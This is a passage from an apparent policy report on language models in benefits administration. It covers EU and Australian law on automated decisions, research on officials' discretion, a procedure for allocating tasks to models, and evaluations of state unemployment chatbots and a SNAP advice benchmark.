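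The EU's Court of Justice read the article broadly in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), although the word "solely" seems to exclude any decision that involves a human. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. If the lender's refusal had been the only decision, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain its method, and the lender did not know the method. The Court avoided this by ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

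*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled what kind of explanation the person can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to learn, in concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which balances both sides' interests.

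That form of explanation suits a credit score. It is harder to give for a language model, whose answers can vary with the wording and from one run to the next. An agency could rerun the file with one fact changed and report the result, but that would show how the model tends to behave and might not explain why it produced the original draft.

Duties under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, depend less on who makes the final decision. The Act classifies a system as high-risk if public authorities are meant to use it to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Some systems for examining asylum claims are also high-risk. Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, resist the tendency to over-rely on it and override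 its output. The agency must assign this oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell people that it is using the system to make or assist decisions about them. Article 86 adds a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in an adverse decision and of the decision's main elements.

Most of these requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the listed uses, which include benefits.

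It is less certain when Article 86, the right to explanation, takes effect. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those delayed. A claimant who invoked Article 86 before December 2027 would probably face the objection that no system yet counts as high-risk. In the meantime, the GDPR rights apply, as does a separate AI Act duty, which began in August 2026, to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot.

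### Australia after Robodebt

Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal legislation, advises agencies in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that a system needs express authority in legislation before it can make a fully automated administrative decision. The legislation must also identify, by position or title, the person with ultimate responsibility, and it usually treats the system's decision as that person's own. Agencies should take advice from the Attorney-General's Department before automating anything that involves discretion, and parliamentary committees will examine whether the system might fetter that discretion.

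Australia has also strengthened appeals since 2024. A claimant who has been through internal review can take a benefits decision to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which considers the facts and law afresh and can substitute its own decision. The tribunal can now publish important rulings and refer systemic problems to ministers and department heads. Carney thinks these measures protect individuals well but doubts they can correct mass errors, because so few people seek review.

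Carney also points to a weakness in appeal rights. Under High Court case law, a "decision" is generally only the final, operative result of a process. While Robodebt was running, the department refused or delayed the formal decisions that would have triggered a right to outside review. An automated step earlier in the process can also harm people without being open to challenge. Carney gives the example of a questionnaire that sorts jobseekers into different levels of support, which may affect whether they can meet the conditions for payment. He would let people challenge that result, but not the output of a tool that only picks which files a fraud investigator examines first.

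The government has not yet created the general legal framework for automation that the royal commission recommended. It consulted on one from November 2024 to January 2025 and then, by Carney's account, did nothing more about it until July 2026. That month it announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework, according to techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). The Nightly's *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules* reports that the industry minister described a "clear code of practice" for the whole public service. A code could be weaker than the legislation the commission had in mind, depending on who enforces it.

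Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, has proposed going further. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes a bill, introduced on 7 September, that would require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, give people a right to fast review and let officials override high-risk systems. Chaney cites an algorithm that determined funding for older people's care for most of a year, with no official able to correct it. The government then allowed corrections only to results that were "clearly incorrect".

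From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*, this new duty applies when a program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making such a decision. Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* explains that the policy must list the kinds of decision and the kinds of information involved. A claimant could learn from the policy that the agency uses a model for claims like theirs, but not whether a model influenced the refusal of their own claim.

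### When an official signs a model's draft

If a benefits agency has a model draft its refusals and an official sign them, the rules written for AI and automated decisions apply differently in each of these places.

| Rule | What brings a decision or system under it | Effect of the official's signature |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | The decision rests solely on automated processing | Takes the decision outside the rule only if the official really decides |
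| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | No meaningful human involvement | Takes the decision outside the rule only if the involvement is meaningful |
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | Authorities are meant to use the system to assess eligibility for benefits | None, though some minor or preparatory tasks are exempt |
| US federal memo | The output is a principal basis for the decision | None in itself, but the agency may argue that the official's own assessment was the basis |
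| Australian privacy duty (from 10 December 2026) | A program makes the decision or does something substantially and directly related to it | Probably none for a drafted refusal |

Under both versions of the GDPR, which duties apply depends on how the official works. Guidelines that European data protection regulators adopted in 2018 require more than a token gesture from the reviewer, who must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. An official who has two minutes per file and sees only the draft would be unlikely to meet this standard.

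*SCHUFA* may extend the EU rule to drafts that officials do read. If officials sign almost every draft unchanged, a claimant can argue that they "draw strongly" on the drafts and that the model therefore made the decision. But the ruling may not reach that far. It concerned a numerical score that one company sold to others, and the Court was worried that neither the seller nor the buyer would have to explain the score. When an agency runs its own model, the claimant has one body to question. Frequent agreement is also weak evidence of reliance, because officials should agree with good drafts. Stronger evidence would be that they also signed drafts with clear mistakes.

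The wider rules also have gaps. The AI Act exempts a system that performs only a preparatory task, if it poses no significant risk and does not profile people. A supplier might claim that exemption for a summariser, even though what a summary omits can decide a case. Under the US memo, an agency can treat a tool as high-impact even when a human oversees the decision, but this depends on what the agency accepts as a "principal basis". FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) describes a narrow reading, in which the federal personnel agency advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact. Benefits agencies could make the same argument about drafts. By contrast, the Australian drafting office counts even a summary prepared for a decision-maker as automated decision-making, although it requires express legal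 authority only when the system makes the decision.

Omissions are the hardest case for rules about automated decisions. Suppose a model's summary of Joan's file leaves out the loading bay, and an official spends an hour reviewing what the summary does include, then refuses her claim. Article 22 and its British replacement probably do not apply because the human involvement was real, yet the model's omission may have decided the outcome.

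In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), an Australian minister approved a grant of land after reading a departmental brief that left out a mining company's submissions about the harm the grant would cause it. The High Court ruled that the law obliged the minister to consider those submissions and that the decision could not stand. Chief Justice Gibbs reasoned that a minister who relies entirely on a summary has not considered a material fact that the summary omits. The same reasoning should apply if a model wrote the summary, at least where the official had a legal duty to consider the missing fact.

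The duties to give notice and reasons, hear the claimant and allow an appeal apply whether a person or a model wrote the draft. If an official's signature takes a system outside the rules on automated decisions, the agency still owes the claimant all of these duties.

A claimant may nevertheless find it hard to prove that a signature was a formality. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court ruled that the official who decides must personally consider the evidence, although subordinates may sift and analyse it first. Five years later, in the same dispute, it ruled that courts should not question an official about how he reached his decision. A claimant today would face a similar obstacle, because a signed refusal looks the same whether the official studied the file or only the draft. Unless the agency keeps the draft, the official's changes and a record of the documents the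 official opened, neither the claimant nor a court may be able to tell which rules applied.

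## Choosing which tasks a model may do

An agency that knows its legal duties must still decide which parts of a claim to give to a model. This is difficult mainly because work that looks clerical often involves discretion. Decades of research on officials' discretion help show where it lies in an agency and what happens to it when a machine takes over the work.

### Discretion on the front line

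Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public and have wide discretion over how to treat them. He argued that these workers' decisions and routines effectively become public policy, whatever the legislature intended. Detailed rules do not prevent this. Welfare regulations, for example, were so long and changed so often that staff could reliably follow only the most basic ones.

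One of his examples is the hospital system for American military veterans, whose rules barred it from treating outpatients. The rules exempted people who needed tests before admission, and doctors seem to have used this exemption for patients they did not expect to admit. When the system began allowing outpatient treatment, one hospital's pre-admission list fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months.

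Lipsky doubted that agencies could remove discretion from such jobs, because many situations are too complicated for written instructions and the public also wants officials to respond to individual circumstances. He wrote that "we are not prepared as a society to abandon decisions about people" to machines. But he also described how officials with too many cases and too little time took shortcuts, which at worst amounted to favouritism and stereotyping.

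### How computers moved discretion to designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes what happened when Dutch agencies automated. Officials who awarded student grants had once known many applicants personally. They might give a woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes, and one department head decided that a student he saw arrive by car could afford to pay for university. From the mid-1960s, computers took over more of the work. By the early 1980s, officials mostly accepted or rejected the computer's proposed result. After a new law in 1986, decisions were made by computer alone, and a person looked at a case only if the student objected.

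The discretion moved to the system's designers. They had to define vague terms, and each definition then applied to every student. A court later rejected their reading of the rules on travel expenses.

Automation ended the guesswork about cars and sewing, but it also made the agencies rigid. Dutch prosecutors could once reduce a speeding fine if a road sign was missing, but the automated system made no allowance for this. Bovens and Zouridis proposed that agencies publish their decision rules, that parliament review them, and that hardship clauses let people raise circumstances the program does not cover.

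Publishing the rules can be difficult. In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) examined Dutch child benefit, where a computer decided 77% of applications in 2014, and income tax, where it decided about 90% of 11 million returns a year. Staff had added to both systems for so long that even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the software. Data analysts had also gained discretion, since they look for patterns that suggest which cases to check.

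*Digital discretion*, a review of earlier research, suggests that computerised discretion can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones. Young, Bullock and Lecy, in *Artificial discretion as a tool of governance*, introduced the term "artificial discretion" to help managers decide whether and how to use AI in work that involves discretion. Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, compares many such systems to an indifferent official and warns that they can make an agency's moral outlook too uniform. Among human staff, a harsh official may have a more sympathetic colleague.

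### When a model interprets the rule in each case

Suppose Joan Pruitt's state has never settled whether thin staffing is good cause for quitting a job. An adjudicator who decides that it is can explain why, and a supervisor can correct her. If a designer writes a definition into a program, a court can read the definition and reject it. But if a language model interprets "good cause" afresh in each file, every output contains an interpretation that nobody at the agency chose. That could also expose the agency to a claim of unlawful delegation.

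A model's interpretation may vary from file to file. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) put each of 500 hard questions from real cases to models several times with identical wording, including the facts and both sides' arguments. Leading models of the time sometimes favoured different parties when asked the same question again, even with the randomness setting at zero. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) also found unstable answers when researchers reworded questions about the ordinary meaning of legal terms while keeping the content as constant as possible.

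These results come from older models and difficult questions, so they do not give an error rate for everyday claims today. Human officials vary too. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, 2026) found that caseworkers departed from official recommendations most often on Mondays and early in the financial year, so a person's chance of an exception may depend partly on when their case is decided.

Newer models may answer more consistently, but that would not solve the whole problem. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses an American judge who asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping. The model gave an unqualified yes, but it gave an unqualified no to some other prompts. Most critics of this practice doubt that a model can reliably find the correct answer, and the paper also questions whether there is only one. If reasonable officials disagree about whether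 thin staffing is good cause, a model that always excludes it has in effect set policy for the whole state, and the supplier's next version could reverse that policy.

An agency can avoid much of this by defining disputed terms in writing and giving the model those definitions to apply. If it chooses to leave a term open, an adjudicator should interpret it.

An agency cannot assume that a general-purpose model will follow its staff's unwritten practices. *Street-Level AI* (2025) tested such models on ranking homeless households for help, and the models' rankings matched neither the formal points system nor caseworkers' decisions. Matching caseworkers' decisions would be a good result only if those decisions were right.

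### Hidden judgement in a clerical task

A child welfare agency in Canada was concerned that it stayed involved with some families longer than they needed. Moon, Tamura and colleagues worked with the agency to see whether language models could track families' progress (*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, 2026). They obtained records of 720 families whose cases ran between January 2022 and June 2025, including 52,748 casenotes. Most families had a service plan that listed activities, such as a parent learning to control his anger.

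For 100 of these families, the researchers ran a small model, Llama 3.1, on about 6,000 casenotes. The model summarised each note, then labelled the summary "yes" or "no" for progress on a planned activity. One researcher labelled the same notes by hand and consulted agency staff about the unclear ones.

In the shortest cases, lasting up to 145 days, the model and the researcher agreed on 80.4% of notes. They would have agreed on about half by chance, so the study also reports Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance was achieved:

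(80.4 − 50.5) ÷ (100 − 50.5) = 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa fell to 0.40 in cases lasting 233 to 387 days and was 0.47 in the longest cases. The model's main fault was marking irrelevant notes as relevant, which it did with 47% of them in the 233-to-387-day group.

Some errors came from the set-up. The model did not understand local acronyms or "Form 1", a term from mental health care. The researchers had also removed names for privacy, which made it hard to tell which parent had done what. A stronger model with a glossary and the full names would probably avoid many of these mistakes.

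Even a better model cannot find the correct label if the agency has not decided what the label means. In one case, the agency planned to get separated parents to work with a family mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating between them herself. Agency staff explained that managers might not count this as progress on the plan, since mediation was outside her job, while frontline workers might count it because such help builds trust with a family.

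Long cases also departed from their plans as new problems arose, such as a parent's house arrest. The model was therefore least reliable in complicated cases, where staff would most want help. Its task did not include making decisions about families, but sorting the notes still required a social worker's judgement.

### What claimants think

The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The surveys tested whether people would accept a few more mistakes in return for a quicker answer, as officials may assume claimants would. Participants chose between waiting, for example, eight weeks for a human decision and getting a faster one from AI with a 5 to 30 percent higher risk of a wrongful refusal.

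Many people were willing to trade a little accuracy for speed, but people on benefits were significantly more reluctant. The British survey was designed to compare the two groups, so about half its participants received Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. Many British participants preferred a human caseworker even if AI were equally fast and accurate.

People not on benefits overestimated how much claimants would trust AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Claimants were better at understanding the other group. Telling participants they could appeal to a human official increased trust only slightly.

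The survey choices were hypothetical and concerned AI that makes the decision, so they do not show how claimants would feel about a model that only forwards their letters. The surveys still suggest that an agency should ask its own claimants before allocating tasks, because general opinion polls and the guesses of people who have never claimed are likely to be misleading.

### Tasks that the law reserves to civil servants

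In the United States, federal rules already reserve some of this work for merit staff, civil servants who are hired and promoted for their ability and protected from political pressure. In 1939, Congress required states to use merit staff for unemployment insurance, after complaints that political appointees were running the new programs badly.

Ho and colleagues set out the current rules and their contradictions. A letter from the Department of Labor in January 2021 reserves four tasks to merit staff:

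- advising a claimant about eligibility for benefits
- analysing facts to determine a claimant's eligibility or an employer's tax liability
- making that determination
- directly supervising the people who do any of this work.

The letter also forbids automated findings of fraud or overpayment. Other workers may enter data, record answers to questionnaires and maintain the software.

Read strictly, the letter rules out a chatbot that tells Joan whether she qualifies, and perhaps also a tool that analyses her file for an adjudicator. But the department's 2012 handbook accepts that some states decide limited issues automatically, such as whether a claimant is available for work. It requires an adjudicator to step in unless the facts "lead to only one conclusion". A state that reads both documents could reasonably be unsure what it is allowed to do.

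Under the narrower rule for food assistance, only merit staff may interview applicants and certify that they qualify. A study for the federal agency in charge concluded that a merit worker must make the final decision in every case, although the regulation does not use those words. On this view, software may "stage the case" by organising the information for the worker. The agency's later guidance on advanced automation, issued in February 2025, relies mainly on a different rule that requires states to report major changes.

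These rules specify who must do a task, but not how well they must do it. They were a response to political patronage, and a state can comply with them fully even if its merit staff approve poor drafts. Reserving personal advice for staff is still a sensible starting point, because anyone who applies general information about a rule to Joan's reasons for quitting is making a judgement.

### Canada's grading by impact

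Canada's federal government grades automated decisions by their likely effect. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Before using one, a department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score places the system at one of four levels.

| Level | Likely impact | Duration and reversibility | Human role |
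|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Brief and reversible | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | Moderate | Short-term and probably reversible | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| III | High | Continuing and difficult to reverse | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | Very high | Permanent and irreversible | A person must make the final decision |

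Higher levels also have stricter requirements in areas such as outside review and explanation, so departments can automate minor decisions without all the controls that major ones need.

Grading systems by impact level has two weaknesses for language models. Strong safeguards can reduce a system's score by 15%, so a system just inside level III can fall to level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. The levels also depend mainly on how serious and lasting a system's effects are, so a department may give a summariser a low level because it makes no decisions itself, regardless of what its summaries omit.

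### Four tests for each task

An agency can combine these ideas into its own procedure. It should first divide the work into tasks that each have one output, such as a forwarded complaint or a summary, because "helping with appeals" is too broad to assess. If a fixed rule can do a task, the agency should use the rule instead of a model. It can then apply four tests to each remaining task.

1. **How much judgement does it need?** Give the same 30 past files to several experienced officials, who work separately. If they often disagree, the task needs judgement, even if it looks clerical.
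2. **How serious is an error?** Consider the worst result that could plausibly happen to a claimant, such as losing the rent money. An average would hide it.
3. **Can the agency reverse it?** Back payments restore the money but not a lost home, and a missed deadline may end the claim altogether.
4. **Would anyone notice?** Name the person who would see the mistake in the normal course of work, and the information that would reveal it.

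The agency should not combine the results into a single score, because a good result on one test could then hide a bad one on another. Each test has its own consequence. If a task needs much judgement, the model may gather and arrange material, but an official must choose the outcome. If an error would be serious and hard to reverse, the official must also work from the original evidence. If nobody would notice an error, the agency should not use the model for the task until it has a way to detect errors, such as regularly checking a sample of outputs. A model may act alone only if a task passes all four tests.

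Applied to Joan's state, the procedure might give these results for six tasks:

| Task | Judgement | Harm from an error | Reversible? | Would anyone notice? | Allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give general information | Low | Usually small, but large for a wrong deadline | Until the deadline passes | Rarely | Model, with sample checks; staff write the wording on deadlines |
| Advise a person on her own eligibility | Often high | Large | Only if she still applies in time | Almost never | Official; the model may explain the rules and help her apply |
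| Send a grievance to the right office | Usually low | Usually small | Yes, by forwarding it | Yes, the office that receives it | Model; staff handle messages about danger or stopped payments |
| Summarise the evidence | High | Large | On appeal, if someone finds the gap | Rarely | Model, as a guide to the file; the official reads the evidence |
| Draft a ruling on disputed facts | High | Large | On appeal, after a wait without money | Partly | Official decides first; the model may then draft |
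| Compare earnings with a threshold | None | Large | Usually, with back payments | Yes, if the notice gives the figures | Fixed code |

Advice on eligibility is a special case because one kind of error does much more harm than the other. If a model wrongly encourages someone to apply, they spend an hour on a form and receive a refusal they can challenge. If it wrongly discourages them, they may lose thousands of dollars and the agency will never know. An agency that lets a model discuss a person's situation should therefore forbid it to tell them that they do not qualify, and have it offer the application form every time.

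If an official records the outcome of a ruling and the main reasons for it before seeing the model's draft, they can check the draft against their own conclusion. Evidence on whether reviewers catch errors in a finished draft gives little reason to rely on review that starts with the draft. Deciding first takes more of the official's time, so the agency will save less than a supplier may have promised.

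An agency can sometimes change a result by changing the process around the task. For example, a claimant can see that an employer is missing if her refusal notice lists the wages the agency counted in each quarter, but probably not if it says only that she earned too little.

### Using a model to write fixed rules

A language model can still help with the last task in the table by drafting the code that does it. People check the code once, before it handles any claims, and the model takes no part in individual cases. This is a form of "rules as code", in which a government publishes an official version of its rules that computers can apply directly.

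Suppose a state requires a worker to have earned at least $2,500 in a set period, with wages in at least two quarters. A model could turn that rule into a short program that checks both conditions. Officials could then test the program on invented workers on either side of each limit, such as one who earned $2,499 and another who earned $10,000 in a single quarter. They should also run past claims through it and investigate every result that differs from the original decision, which may reveal an exception the model left out or a mistake staff had been making for years.

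The Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports four experiments with food assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, using rules from seven American states. The 2024 models could help produce code from policy documents, and they did better when the logic was simple, the instructions were detailed and they had the official text. More complex work still needed outside knowledge and repeated human correction.

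Another of the experiments, which used the models as chatbots, shows why omissions need particular attention. Two evaluators, who were not experts in the states' policies, scored answers from 1 to 5. Answers about who qualifies for a whole programme averaged 4.2 for being current and specific to the state but only 2.0 for completeness. Answers about a single condition, such as the income limit, scored 3.1 for completeness. Current models are much stronger, but it is still sensible to convert a policy manual one condition at a time and have a person tick off each clause.

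This approach returns discretion to the designers whom Bovens and Zouridis described, but lets others see how they used it. A lawyer can compare the code with the statute, a court can reject one line of it, and the agency can then rerun every claim that line affected. These checks don't happen automatically, and when the Digital Government Hub did its work, no American government agency made its eligibility code openly available. Robodebt's code also did what its designers intended, so reviewers must check whether the rule is lawful as well as whether the program follows it.

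Fixed code is unsuitable for deciding whether a term such as "good cause" applies, so the program should pass that question to an adjudicator. Bovens and Zouridis cite Dutch research in which computer support generally improved the legal quality of decisions, but most of the errors arose where the system covered only part of a case, because officials relied on it too heavily. The adjudicator's screen should therefore list the questions that the program has not answered.

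## Checking the advice a model gives to claimants

Wrong advice can persuade someone like Joan Pruitt not to apply, which defeats her claim before the agency has made any decision she could appeal. If she applies and the agency refuses her, wrong advice can also make her miss the deadline to appeal. A chatbot might give her California's 30-day limit when her own state allows only 10 days.

Wrong advice about reporting income can harm claimants later. Suppose Joan works a few shifts while on benefit, and the chatbot tells her to report wages in the week her employer pays them, but her state counts them in the week she earned them. If she follows this advice, every report she files will be wrong. The agency may then demand money back, and under Michigan's old system she might have been accused of fraud. Households that receive too much food assistance typically have to repay the excess even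 if the error wasn't their fault, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities.

### What the states' chatbots told people

Ho and colleagues searched state websites and found chatbots in 25 states. They asked each one how to file for unemployment insurance, which documents to have ready, and whether someone who quit over health problems could qualify. They counted an answer as helpful if it dealt with the question or linked to a page that did. Fourteen chatbots gave a helpful answer about filing, eight about documents and six about quitting.

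| Helpful answers | States |
|---|---|
| All three | Florida, Indiana, Michigan, Mississippi, South Dakota |
| Two | California (filing, quitting); Connecticut and North Carolina (filing, documents) |
| One | Colorado, Georgia, Massachusetts, New Jersey, Virginia, Wisconsin (filing); Maine (documents) |
| None | Arizona, Arkansas, Delaware, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, New York, Ohio, Utah; Texas, which passed the user to a person |

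The five chatbots that answered everything were also the only ones that appeared to use generative AI to compose their replies. Of the other 20, most of them FAQ-style, nine gave a helpful answer about filing, three about documents and one about quitting. In an earlier round in August 2024, only Indiana's chatbot had appeared to use generative AI.

Awards and official accuracy claims were poor guides to quality. New York's chatbot had won an award for innovation but could not answer any of the three questions. Georgia had announced that its chatbot identified requests accurately 99% of the time, but the chatbot failed on the documents.

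A few replies could have discouraged people from claiming. When the researchers asked about documents, New Jersey's chatbot replied that federal pandemic benefits had ended, which a reader could take to mean that unemployment benefits were no longer available. Colorado's reply about quitting over ill health included a warning that quitting without good cause just to get benefits is fraud and could lead to criminal penalties. That warning might well deter a sick person from claiming.

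The researchers then put eleven harder questions to the five generative chatbots, on matters such as earnings rules, labour disputes and overpayments.

| State | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Could not verify | The wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Said claimants must do three job-search activities a week; the rule is two |
| Mississippi | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Applied a $780 minimum to the wrong period |
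| Florida | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Held that $7,000 is less than $4,500 |
| Michigan | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Counted the wrong four quarters |
| South Dakota | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | Gave a wage period that ended after the spell of unemployment |

Together the five systems answered 39 of 55 questions correctly. Each was asked only eleven questions, so the one-answer gap between Indiana and Florida means little, though South Dakota's system was clearly weaker.

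The kind of error is more informative than the ranking. All five wrong answers, and the two that the researchers could not verify, concerned numbers or dates. The chatbots sometimes gave no answer when asked whether a labour dispute or an unhappy workplace might affect a claim, but they made no outright mistakes on those questions.

### Errors in sums, dates and thresholds

To see whether a worker has earned enough, a state looks at wages in a 12-month stretch called the base period. Florida requires total wages in that period to be at least 1.5 times the wages in the highest quarter. The researchers described a worker who had earned $7,000, with $3,000 of it in one quarter. The sum is short:

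1.5 × $3,000 = $4,500, and $7,000 is more than $4,500.

Florida's chatbot stated the formula correctly but then wrongly concluded that $7,000 was not enough. Today's leading models would be very unlikely to make this arithmetic mistake, but an agency may be using an older or cheaper one. The correct formula also makes the false conclusion more convincing, because a claimant who looks up the formula will find that it is right.

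The chatbot's mistake on Michigan was about dates. The state's base period is the first four of the last five completed quarters before the claim. The researchers asked about someone who became unemployed and filed between 5 January and 4 April 2020. The last five completed quarters were the final quarter of 2018 and all four quarters of 2019, so the base period ran from October 2018 to September 2019. The chatbot stated the rule and listed the five quarters correctly, but then picked the last four, which make up calendar year 2019.

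Suppose a man earned $4,000 in the last quarter of 2018 and $2,500 in the next one, was then ill until October 2019, and earned $1,000 before losing his job in January. The correct base period contains $6,500 of wages. The chatbot's version contains $3,500, so he could easily conclude that he had earned too little. If a form asked him for his base-period wages, he would also report the wrong ones. (The article's text counts Michigan's answer to another base-period question as wrong too, but its table marks that answer correct.)

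South Dakota's chatbot gave a threshold of $1,700 in at least two quarters. The researchers could not find this threshold on the state's website, in its handbook or in its unemployment law, so it was probably a fabrication.

An error is harder to spot when a chatbot attaches a real figure to the wrong condition. Mississippi requires at least $780 in the highest quarter of the base period, but its chatbot gave the requirement as $780 across the whole period. A woman who had earned $200 in every quarter would seem to qualify and would waste an application. In August 2024, Indiana's chatbot made a similar mistake that could do more harm, because it could discourage eligible workers from applying. Its reply gave the requirement as $2,500 in a single quarter, but the state handbook it linked to required $2,500 over the last six months of the base period. Someone who had earned $1,300 in every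 quarter would meet the real requirement with $2,600 but would seem ineligible from the chatbot's reply.

### When the claimant starts from a mistake

Language models sometimes accept a false statement in a question. Ho and colleagues tested five systems for this with a user who had left a job because of an unpleasant boss and said they knew "for a fact" that people who leave because they are dissatisfied can still claim benefits. None of the systems confirmed this. Four restated the general rules and added that some causes of dissatisfaction, such as unsafe conditions, could be good cause for leaving. Florida's system replied, "Thank you. What else can I help you with today?"

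That is encouraging, but it is only one question, and the user's mistake was in their own favour. It does more harm when people wrongly think they are ineligible and the model agrees. Answering yes to "I quit, so I can't claim, can I?" would end Joan's claim. This kind of mistake is also common. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (Jo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an older study in which about half of the people eligible for food assistance thought they were not.

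A question can also assume a false premise while asking about something else. If Joan asks, "Since I have 30 days to appeal, should I wait for my payslips?", a model could give sensible advice about payslips and leave the wrong deadline uncorrected. An agency should test all of these forms, using real mistakes from calls to its call centre.

### Follow-up questions and web search

*Public Benefits Bench* (2026) is a much larger test, with 459 scenarios written by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. The scenarios are about the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main American food-assistance scheme, and cover every state. Published scores come from a random sample of 230 scenarios. The company tests general-purpose models such as Claude and Gemini, which many claimants already consult, not the agencies' own chatbots.

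Each scenario has an opening question, such as whether a one-off work bonus affects eligibility in Indiana, and background facts that come out only in conversation. One model gives the advice, another plays the client, and a third marks the advice against criteria that SNAP experts have validated. In June 2026, Vals AI ran 12 models with and without web search, and with and without a conversation. The average scores were:

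| | Single reply | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| No web search | 28.2% | 52.7% |
| Web search | 32.7% | 58.4% |

Conversation alone added 24.5 points, and web search alone added 4.5. Two of the models did slightly worse with search. Vals AI's explanation is that good interviews make human caseworkers accurate too, since the right answer often depends on something the client has not mentioned.

Part of the gain may instead come from information given to the simulated client. In the sample conversation that Vals AI published, a client asks how long unused benefits stay on a card in Missouri after eligibility ends. The model playing the client had notes listing points a good answer should cover, including Missouri's actual rule. The adviser asked no questions, but the client asked five specific follow-up questions that a real claimant would rarely know to ask, including ones about the notice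 period and which transactions count as activity.

By 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the top score, 76.93%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 74.90%. The best score on the slightly different June version was 71.7%, according to Vals AI. Guarino also reports clear progress in *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, after putting one question about SNAP's asset limits to about 45 models. But a newer model does not always give better advice. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70.64%, six points below Opus 5, so an agency that accepts a supplier's upgrade without retesting could make its advice worse.

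A score of 77% means that the answers met 77% of the criteria. It does not mean that 23% of answers are false, because an answer also loses marks for leaving something out. In the Missouri conversation, the adviser wrote that it could not establish which of two permitted rules the state used, and told the client to spend the money by the earlier of the two possible dates. This advice was safe but met three of the five criteria. Another answer could meet six of seven criteria and still get the deadline wrong. The marking is also imperfect. The judge model agreed with human experts on 80.6% of a sample of 124 criteria, and was usually stricter when they disagreed.

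Some of the scores by topic are based on very few questions. Vals AI reports scores ranging from 86.1% on certification periods to 41.2% on denials, but the first topic had only two questions and the second had three. Fraud, at 41.5%, had six, as did citizenship and immigration status. These are too few to show which topics are hard. The 12 models averaged between 55% and 60% on the four topics with at least 20 questions, which were income, work requirements, household composition and the use of benefit cards.

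The experts who reviewed the results thought models struggled most with local office procedures, recent changes in the law and questions that combine several rules. An agency can help with the first two because it has the manuals and knows when the rules change. A chatbot that searches those documents might do considerably better than a general-purpose model searching the web, but the benchmark has not yet tested one.

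### What claimants do with the answers

The harm from a wrong answer depends partly on whether the person checks it. Jo and colleagues interviewed ten people who had applied for SNAP and been refused at least once. Each read a mock refusal letter and questioned a chatbot built on GPT-4o and Indiana's policy manual. Five accepted its answers without further checking, although the researchers had stressed that it could be wrong. Others said they would confirm the answers on the official website or by calling the office, which would bring back much of the work the chatbot was meant to save.

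The participants liked avoiding an hour on hold, and some expected to feel less judged. "You can ask questions all day long and it's not gonna care," one said. They also wanted replies to show where in the regulations a rule came from, and some wanted a person to conduct interviews about difficult circumstances. Several talked as if the chatbot would decide their claim, though it only gave information.

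The study recruited ten people on Reddit, nine of them with degrees, and no real benefits depended on their answers, so it cannot show how common any of this is among claimants. But a warning that had so little effect on a fairly confident group is a weak safeguard. Customer satisfaction is also a weak check. Ho and colleagues describe a British experiment in which chatbots slightly slowed people's search for information but made the task feel easier and increased their trust in AI.

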